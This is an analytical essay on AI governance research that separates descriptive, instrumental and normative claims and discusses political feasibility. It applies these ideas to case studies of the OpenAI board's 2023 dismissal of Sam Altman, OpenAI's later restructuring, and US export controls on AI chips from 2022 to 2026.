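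Different evidence would refute the two parts of the descriptive claim, "can" and "probably won't". A shareholder agreement that reserves such decisions to the chief executive would refute "can". "Probably won't" is harder to refute, because a board's vote for a halt wouldn't prove wrong a researcher who had given it a 5% chance. But if a colleague had given it a 50% chance, the vote was ten times as likely on the colleague's estimate, and a few more results like that would show who understands boards better.

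The instrumental claim fails if the change wouldn't have the promised effect. Directors appointed by someone else may vote as the founder's appointees did, perhaps because both groups get their information from the same chief executive. Or the change may take a year when the run takes two months. Someone who wants the run to continue can accept the instrumental claim, and would treat it as a reason to protect the founder's right to appoint directors.

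No record of votes could refute the normative claim. An opponent has to argue against it, for example by saying that a halt would let a less careful rival take the lead, or that directors owe investors a finished model. A researcher can check whether the rival is less careful, but two people who agree on every probability may still disagree about how much danger is worth accepting to get a medical discovery earlier.

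### Why keep the claims apart

Dafoe's agenda put AI politics and ideal governance in different clusters, and political scientists who study international rules for AI divide their work in a similar way. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) distinguish empirical from normative research. Empirical researchers describe how binding the rules are and whether a central institution oversees them, then try to explain the pattern by the power of large states, shared interests or ideas. Normative researchers develop standards for the rules and apply them, asking what justice and democracy require of both the process that produces the rules and the results of those rules.

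The role of technology companies shows the difference. Tallberg and colleagues want to know empirically what rules the companies prefer, whether international bodies let them take part, whether they do, and what they get changed. The normative questions are whether the people affected had a say and what entitles a company-led body to issue guidelines. Proof that a company rewrote a clause would answer part of the empirical inquiry but wouldn't settle the normative one, since the new clause might be better even if the process was indefensible.

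The practical reason to separate prediction from judgment is that people with opposed goals can then check the same analysis. A campaigner who wants a training run halted and an investor who wants it finished both need to know whether four board votes are enough to stop it. If the researcher writes instead that the board is neglecting its duty, the investor will probably stop reading, and the researcher loses the reader with the strongest motive to find mistakes. The campaigner also suffers if the researcher reports a 5% chance as 30% out of hope, because she may then spend a year lobbying directors who were never going to change their minds.

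Researchers can keep the two kinds of claim separate and still work together. Tallberg and colleagues want the two approaches combined when someone evaluates an existing arrangement. For example, a person who thinks directors ought to be independent of the founder has to say what independence requires, perhaps that they hold no shares in the founder's other companies. Anyone can then count the directors who meet that requirement.

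### Where values enter the map

Flynn's definition and Stein-Perlman's sequence of steps both include a goal, so a sceptic can reply that the field was never neutral. But a goal only explains why someone did the analysis, and doesn't change facts such as how many votes a halt requires. The goal does cause errors if the researcher lists only the actions worth encouraging and then divides 100% of the probability among them, though a list presented as partial is selective without being wrong. The board may do something that nobody in the field hoped for, such as selling the company, so every probability on a list that leaves this out but adds up to 100% will be too high.

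Values also determine which outcomes researchers measure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm directly covered harm to them, and participants struggled to rate that risk. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. The result is selective even with that warning, and it would be false to present the score without it as expert opinion on the welfare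 of AI systems.

Strategists' aims and funders are a more serious worry. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting. Influence over a design mostly affects which questions people get asked. But strategists' aims can also bias their estimates, which makes their account of the actors wrong. A campaigner who needs donations has a reason to describe the board as nearly persuaded, and a lab's policy staff have a reason to describe it as vigilant. Neither has to lie, because a guess about seven people's motives leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking. The best check available is to collect forecasts from both before the board meets and score them over many such meetings. If each side keeps erring in the direction of its hopes, its values are biasing its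 forecasts.

### What an actor can do

Normative claims depend on descriptive ones through the principle that "ought implies can". If the board has no way to stop the run, it's false that the board ought to stop it, although it may be true that the board ought to seek the power to do so. Feasibility therefore matters to both kinds of work. Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, placed it within positive policy analysis, which studies what is the case. He complained that people could point to the constraints behind economic or technical feasibility but used "political feasibility" much more loosely.

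Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Their account separates hard constraints, which rule an outcome out, from soft constraints, which only make it less likely. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, counts contradictions and violations of the laws of nature as hard constraints. Some hard constraints hold only for a time or for one actor, such as the absolute limit of a builder's budget. Economic systems, institutions and culture impose soft constraints. She turns the distinction into two definitions:

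BF(O) if and only if there is an action A with P(O | A) > 0

SF(O) = P(O | best available A)

An outcome has binary feasibility if someone can do something that gives it any chance of happening. Its scalar feasibility is the probability that it happens if someone takes the action most likely to produce it. Lawford-Smith considers the binary test too weak to be much use in politics, because it excludes only what is strictly impossible. The scalar version lets people weigh how feasible a proposal is against how desirable and risky it is.

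An action must belong to an agent, which can be one person or an organised group. In her example, a union of fruit pickers can bring in a vineyard's grapes before they rot. A crowd with no means of deciding together isn't an agent, even if it has enough people to pick the grapes. The engineers at a lab are often like this crowd. They could end a training run by all walking out, but no engineer can do that alone, and the group can't choose to do it unless its members have some way to agree.

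Lawford-Smith treats other people's motivation as a soft constraint on an actor but leaves out the actor's own, because otherwise anyone could escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) gives the example of an American senator deciding whether to vote for a health care bill. Voting for it may well lose the senator the next election. That risk has no bearing on whether voting for the bill is feasible, but it matters a great deal when forecasting the vote.

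An outcome's feasibility can be very different from its likelihood, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the directors vote to halt the run, a 90% chance that the run stops if they do, and no other way for it to stop. The likelihood of a halt is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, but its feasibility for the board is 90%. For a campaigner whose best effort would raise the chance of the vote to 8%, the feasibility is 7.2%. A researcher who calls a halt feasible therefore has to name the actor, because the claim is reasonable for the directors but would mislead the campaigner. In the formula for comparing levers, feasibility leaves out the factor for whether the actor uses the lever, which a forecaster has to include.

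Philosophers still dispute the account. Some object that in ordinary speech, whatever stops people from trying counts against feasibility. Lawford-Smith concedes this only for extremes such as addiction or phobia. The dispute matters little for forecasting as long as the forecaster estimates motive separately. David Wiens, another philosopher, argues that hard limits on money, institutions and motivation lie behind the soft constraints, so two goals may each be attainable but not both together. Silva replies that resources differ from actor to actor, and that one should assess each goal separately before asking which can be combined. Wiens's point still matters for small bodies. A board that meets one day a month might be able to halt a training run or replace the chief executive, but perhaps not both in the same month.

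Treating the unlikely as impossible is a common mistake. Lawford-Smith opens with the abolition of slavery and the legal emancipation of women, two changes that people could once have doubted were feasible. A strategist who rounds a 4.5% chance down to zero will never find out what would raise it, and gives the directors an excuse for doing nothing. The campaigner's effort adds only 2.7 percentage points to the chance of a halt, but if she values a halt forty times as much as a small reform she could certainly win, working for the halt is still a slightly better use of her year.

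The opposite mistake is to assume that a desirable action is available. People often make it when they plan what "we" or "society" should do without identifying an actor who could do it. Part of the Delphi study is easy to misread in this way. Participants estimated harm by 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards, and if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, was about 21.5% without new safeguards and 12% with them. But the survey didn't specify the efforts, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have imagined different policies. The survey also didn't include a question about how likely the efforts were, so the 12% is only a forecast of the risk if they are made. A reader who takes it as the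 outlook for 2030 has assumed that governments and companies will do what the reader would like.

### Responsibility, ability and motive

The same survey asked how responsible different groups are for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Participants gave developers of general-purpose AI a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although participants judged them, along with users, the most vulnerable.

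Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to lead, its capability in skills and resources, and its causal influence on the harm, so these ratings alone don't show who can do something about AI. An actor that a participant would score 5 for obligation, 2 for capability and 5 for influence might get an overall 4, and so might one that scores 4 on all three, although the first may be unable to act. The written comments suggest that participants did reason in different ways. One gave the public a low rating because it lacks "both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks, which is a reason based on capability. Another rated governments highly because protecting the public ultimately falls to them, which is a reason based on obligation and would apply even to a government that lacked the capability.

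A strategist who used the responsibility ratings to judge who can influence AI could overlook suppliers of computing power. The survey grouped them with suppliers of data, and participants gave the combined group comparatively low responsibility. But the group includes cloud providers, which can cut off a customer's training run. Whether a provider would be to blame for not doing so is a separate question. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement over vulnerability as largely factual and disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, since more data wouldn't settle where liability in a supply chain should lie.

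The survey also didn't ask how likely any actor was to act, but Saeri and colleagues offer an economic argument about this. A developer that slows down for safety bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so without outside pressure the actors judged most responsible have "structural reasons not to act". Competition also gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups participants rely on most, could fail together. This is plausible, and some participants mentioned race pressures in their comments. But the argument describes an incentive common to all developers. A particular lab may have other incentives that outweigh it, such as fear of a lawsuit or of losing its safety staff, and a researcher would have to study that lab to find out.

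### When a description changes what it describes

People read descriptions of themselves and their rivals and act on them, so predicting what actors will do can change what they do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, applied this point to talk of an AI race between nations. They separated the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race, and named corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict among the dangers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up the argument, concluding that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

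For example, suppose two governments will each rush their AI programme only if they think the other is more than 50% likely to be rushing. Both put that chance at 30%, so neither rushes. Then one of them reads an influential report, raises its estimate to 60% and speeds up. The other notices, revises its own estimate and speeds up too. A year later the report looks accurate, although it was wrong when it was published.

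People disagree about how closely this resembles the United States and China. In 2018 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's later, stronger conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the race to human-level AI is mainly between American companies. It also quotes an account of private conversations with senior Biden officials, in which every move was meant to keep China from getting there first. If that account is accurate, the belief that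 China was racing shaped American policy whether or not it was true.

Many of those who repeat the story gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The article draws largely on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for his view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies in both countries use the race to justify a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which the public accepts risks to privacy and security now for a lasting lead. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America would beat China through innovation and should not burden developers with European-style rules.

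Cruz's argument makes three claims. The first, that China is competing to lead in AI, is descriptive. There is good evidence for it, though much less for the stronger claim about superintelligence and permanent dominance. The second, that lighter rules would help American companies win, is instrumental, and researchers could test it by comparing how fast companies develop AI under different rules. The third, that Congress should therefore leave developers alone, is normative, and it also depends on winning being worth the harm that the missing rules would have prevented. People's motives for making an argument don't refute any part of it, but they are a good reason to check each part separately.

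Strategists' forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict, though on a smaller scale. If a respected researcher publishes a 5% chance that the board will ever halt a run, employees may stop taking their worries to the directors, and the chance may fall to 2%. Or the forecast could embarrass the directors into asking for a monthly safety briefing, and the chance may rise to 15%. Whether to publish is a normative decision, and a researcher may reasonably keep a forecast private for a while. Changing the number to get a better reaction is different, because readers would rely on an estimate its author doesn't believe. A researcher who publishes can record the estimate and its date beforehand, and add a second estimate of the chance of a halt if the directors read the first.

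## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had full legal authority to do so. By the following Wednesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him were leaving the board. A researcher who knew only OpenAI's legal documents would have known that the board could dismiss Altman but would have had no reason to expect it to take him back.

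### What the directors were entitled to do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, with a cap on what investors could earn. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit's board sat at the top, and the nonprofit owned a management company that controlled the business. Investors and employees had signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern the business and run it for charitable purposes. Microsoft, the biggest investor, had a minority economic interest and no seat on the board. As Confino (2023) explained that week, the directors didn't answer to shareholders, because OpenAI's charter gave them a primary duty to humanity.

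The board had six directors. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The other four, who formed a majority, were Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and three independent directors who owned no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre.

### From Friday to Wednesday

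The board said in Friday's announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said it expected "a seamless transition". Brockman was supposed to step down as chair but keep his job, but he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports of three more departures that day, including the director of research.

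Murati then pushed to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft hired Altman to help lead a new AI team, and on Monday OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to follow him there unless every director resigned and he and Brockman returned. Early reports counted about 500 signatures. By that night 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he had never meant to harm the company.

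The three independent directors still had a majority, and they may briefly have had an alternative in a merger with Anthropic. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that, according to Sutskever's later testimony, Anthropic initially showed "excitement" about the possibility, but no merger followed. Late on Tuesday, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and the new board opened a review of what had happened.

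### Powers, motives and information

The directors knew a lot about Altman. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had written it up at the board's request (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He sent the 52-page document only to the independent directors, according to the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*. Toner testified that no single incident caused the dismissal and that the concerns included Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). The independent directors held no shares, so they could act on such concerns without losing money. But they couldn't run OpenAI themselves, so they needed executives and engineers to keep working for whomever they appointed.

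Altman immediately lost his job as chief executive and his board seat, and he had no legal means of recovering either. But he could work elsewhere, and he presumably knew the staff and investors far better than the three outside directors could.

The employees had no vote. Many were probably loyal to Altman, and many also had money at stake. According to press reports from that autumn, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The turmoil put that sale in doubt. Nobody can tell from the signatures on their letter how much money mattered compared with loyalty, fear of a collapse or pressure from colleagues. The employees also lacked an explanation. They complained in the letter that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations despite many requests. Neowin's *Over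 half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter.

Microsoft had put billions of dollars into a company it couldn't direct. The board hadn't consulted the largest investors before it dismissed Altman, according to Fortune (2023). But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had rights to use its technology and could afford to hire its whole staff. It also had good reason to prefer a working OpenAI under Altman, because absorbing 770 people would have been expensive and would have left the company it had invested in without staff. The other investors couldn't vote the directors out but could withhold money in future, and they pressed for Altman's return.

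### How the threat to leave overcame the board

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, while effective power is the ability to achieve the decision's intended result. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but they wanted a functioning OpenAI under someone else, and for that they needed other people's cooperation.

At first the staff, like the crowd in Lawford-Smith's vineyard, had no way of deciding together, but the letter gave them one. Microsoft made the threat much less risky for each of them. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* quotes the staff as writing that Microsoft had "assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees". They could leave together and carry on with similar work on computers that Microsoft already owned.

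The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that the employees also alleged the board had told the company's executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A charity with a duty to humanity might reasonably close a laboratory rather than see it do harm. But closing OpenAI would have stopped very little, because the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, whose directors had no such duty, and the board would have lost its influence over it.

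Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and because the directors gave way, nobody knows how many of the 747 signatories would have left. The directors' authority still gave them some leverage, because only they could appoint their successors. Everyone who wanted Altman back had to negotiate with them, which is probably why he returned without a board seat and had to accept a review.

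### A map drawn the day before

Suppose that on 16 November a researcher had estimated the probability that Altman, if the board dismissed him, would be chief executive again within a month. The charter would have suggested a very low figure, perhaps 3%. The researcher would have found no veto players outside the board, since four directors were enough to dismiss him and no investor could overrule them, and few boards reverse such a decision within weeks.

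A researcher who also asked who could leave, where they would go and how quickly might have split the forecast into a 40% chance that most of the staff would threaten to leave, a 65% chance that Altman would return if they did, and a 5% chance that he would return if they didn't. The overall chance of his return would then be 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 29%. These numbers are invented with the benefit of hindsight, and his return is still unlikely. But the researcher would have known to watch for signs of a mass threat to leave. Once the board had declined to give details and Microsoft had offered everyone a job, the researcher might reasonably have raised the chance of such a threat to 80%, which would raise the chance of Altman's return to 53%.

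Most of this was public, including that Microsoft supplied the computing power and that rivals wanted OpenAI's engineers. Outsiders would have found it harder to judge how loyal the staff would be to Altman, and even the directors misjudged it.

### Weak power or poor execution?

On a rival account, the board had enough power and wasted it. The best evidence comes from the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns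 about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary needs some caution because a committee of the board that replaced the old one commissioned the review, and OODA Loop (2024) noted that the full report had not been published. But the events also suggest serious mistakes. The directors had 52 pages of allegations but gave the public one vague phrase, which left employees to guess whether the offence was fraud, a dangerous discovery or a personal quarrel. They chose Murati as interim chief executive, and she then worked to reverse their decision, although Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". The board would have had a better chance of success if it had secured Murati's support, briefed Microsoft an hour ahead and given staff two or three documented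 examples.

It is hard to say how much these steps would have helped, because each carried its own danger. If the board had told executives or Microsoft in advance, Altman might have heard of the plan while he still ran the company and rallied the staff before the vote. The board was secretive partly because it was weak. Giving detailed reasons might have reduced the number of signatures, but the share sale would still have been in doubt and Microsoft could still have hired anyone who wanted to leave. The board's poor execution largely explains why the revolt was so fast and so nearly unanimous, but it doesn't explain why people without a vote could decide the matter. If the staff had been unable to leave, the board would probably have survived the same mistakes.

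### The attorneys general

In 2024 Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The plan brought in the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had played no part in the events of November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. For OpenAI's nonprofit, the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

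Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), this left Altman "only partway toward his goal".

The two attorneys general did better than the 2023 board partly because employees could not undermine their authority by leaving. Engineers could move to Microsoft, but the charity's assets and legal duties would stay behind. OpenAI also needed the attorneys general to accept a new structure that would attract capital, and an objection from either could have led to a long court case while investors waited. The 2023 board had nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

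The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, through a special class of shares described in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission or a weakening of those shares.

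Under the safety conditions, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the Group. The committee can order measures up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

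Critics disagree about what this is worth. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and calls the result a "substantial improvement" on that plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calls the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The events of 2023 partly support him, since the nonprofit tried to impose a decision then and failed.

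Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to change its structure, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. Ruwitch (2026) reports that he wanted both men removed, the for-profit company dismantled, and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. She 
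said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, as quoted in The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left the new structure in place and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

### Who could remove the chief executive or halt a release now

The Group's board can dismiss Altman, and the Foundation's board can replace the Group's directors if they refuse. The two boards have mostly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eleven Foundation directors, including Altman. Of the four directors who dismissed him, only D'Angelo remains. Kolter attends the Group's board without a vote. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). The other nine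 sit on both boards, so the Foundation is unlikely to overrule the Group unless several directors change their minds. The attorneys general can't dismiss a chief executive. California's can ask a San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum, but that would take far longer than five days.

Altman or the Group's board can hold back a release, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt one against their wishes. The committee's authority over training is less clear. It oversees safety practices in model development as well as deployment, and OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but the memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases. The committee also depends on the information it gets. Kolter must receive all the information that the Group's directors regularly get, but this doesn't help if management withholds something from the directors too, as the 2023 directors believed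 Altman had done. At least one Foundation director is publicly worried about safety. Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Staff could still threaten to leave. They would have other employers to choose from, and many own shares whose value depends on the company's prospects. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 without settling the timing. After a listing, employees would no longer have to wait for a negotiated sale to sell their shares, but a board dispute could cut the shares' value within minutes. Microsoft has less power over OpenAI than it had, because it gave up its exclusive right to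 supply OpenAI's cloud computing, though Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's services.

Halting a release would probably provoke less resistance than dismissing Altman again. If a product were delayed by three months, employees would still have their jobs and their chief executive, so they would have no departing leader to follow. If the committee can also show them the test results behind its decision, they will have the kind of evidence that the directors withheld in 2023.

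## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Chinese AI labs have no equally good alternative to Nvidia's chips, and since October 2022 the US government has used that dependence to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get. It has changed how strict the limit is several times. By 2026 Nvidia had permission to sell China a chip about three times as powerful as the one the US first restricted, and the main obstacle to those sales was the Chinese government.

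### From Zeiss to Nvidia

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. The production of an advanced AI chip has several. Maas includes the hardware supply chain among the key actors. It starts with Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's lithography machines. These machines project circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet type needed for the smallest features. TSMC then makes the processor to Nvidia's design, and a handful of other companies supply the fast memory that goes beside it.

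| Stage | Main companies | Home government |
|---|---|---|
| Optics for lithography | Zeiss | Germany |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |

Each government licenses exports from its own territory, but the United States also claims authority, under the foreign direct product rule, over certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some, so TSMC needs American permission to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer even if the chip never enters the United States. TSMC could in theory refuse to comply, but it would risk losing the American machines, software and customers it depends on.

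The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on licences. It can block exports of chips or of the tools for making them. A ban on chips takes effect from the next shipment, though buyers keep the chips they already have. A ban on tools has little effect at first but a much larger one later, because it limits how many chips China can make for itself.

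### Tightening the limits, 2022 to January 2025

On 7 October 2022 BIS required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded both of two limits, one on processing performance and one on how fast the chip exchanges data with others. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without permission. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits, so Nvidia cut the chip's data exchange speed by a third, left its processing performance almost unchanged, and sold the result to China as the A800. It later did much the same with the more powerful H100 to make the H800. These sales were legal. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s.

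BIS measures a chip's processing by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the limit was 4,800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed, so any chip above that limit needed a licence, and added a limit on performance per area of silicon to stop companies from combining many small chips. The new rules covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 but very fast memory, so it was weak for training models but good for running them.

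American officials also needed allies, because ASML and Japanese toolmakers could sell China much of the equipment that American toolmakers no longer could. The Dutch government had withheld export licences for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019. After months of American persuasion, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September with rules on the more advanced of ASML's older-generation machines. The choice was difficult for both governments. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and Chinese factories had bought heavily before the restrictions took effect.

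The Biden administration extended the controls to fast memory in December 2024. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, saying they were worried about its security.

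That December President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny such licences and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A seller couldn't ship more than half as many chips to China as it shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. The government may have required this route for legal reasons, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and lawyers had questioned the earlier 15% arrangement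 on that ground.

*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. American officials had by then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not given its approval. In August the Chinese government let in its first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the government required each company to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

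By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to cross the border, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason for stopping.

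The figures are hard to reconcile. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia recorded for the quarter. If Kessler was right, nearly all of them must also have reached Hong Kong after his testimony. Either the count is too high, or Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales.

A legal sale of an H200 to China had four veto players: BIS, Nvidia, the customer and the Chinese government. From January 2026 the first three were mostly willing. American officials can therefore block a sale on their own but can't make one happen, and a forecast of China's H200 supply based only on American policy would have been badly wrong.

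### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because this was a service and nothing was shipped to the customer.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. At the round speed used earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is high enough to exempt small customers but low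 enough to rule out the largest runs. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets certain conditions. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the power to regulate remote access, because BIS had supported a bill to do so, apparently thinking it needed one. A data centre owner could cite that history in court, though the export control statute shields most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. A foreign company might also decide that complying is cheaper than losing its next delivery from Nvidia.

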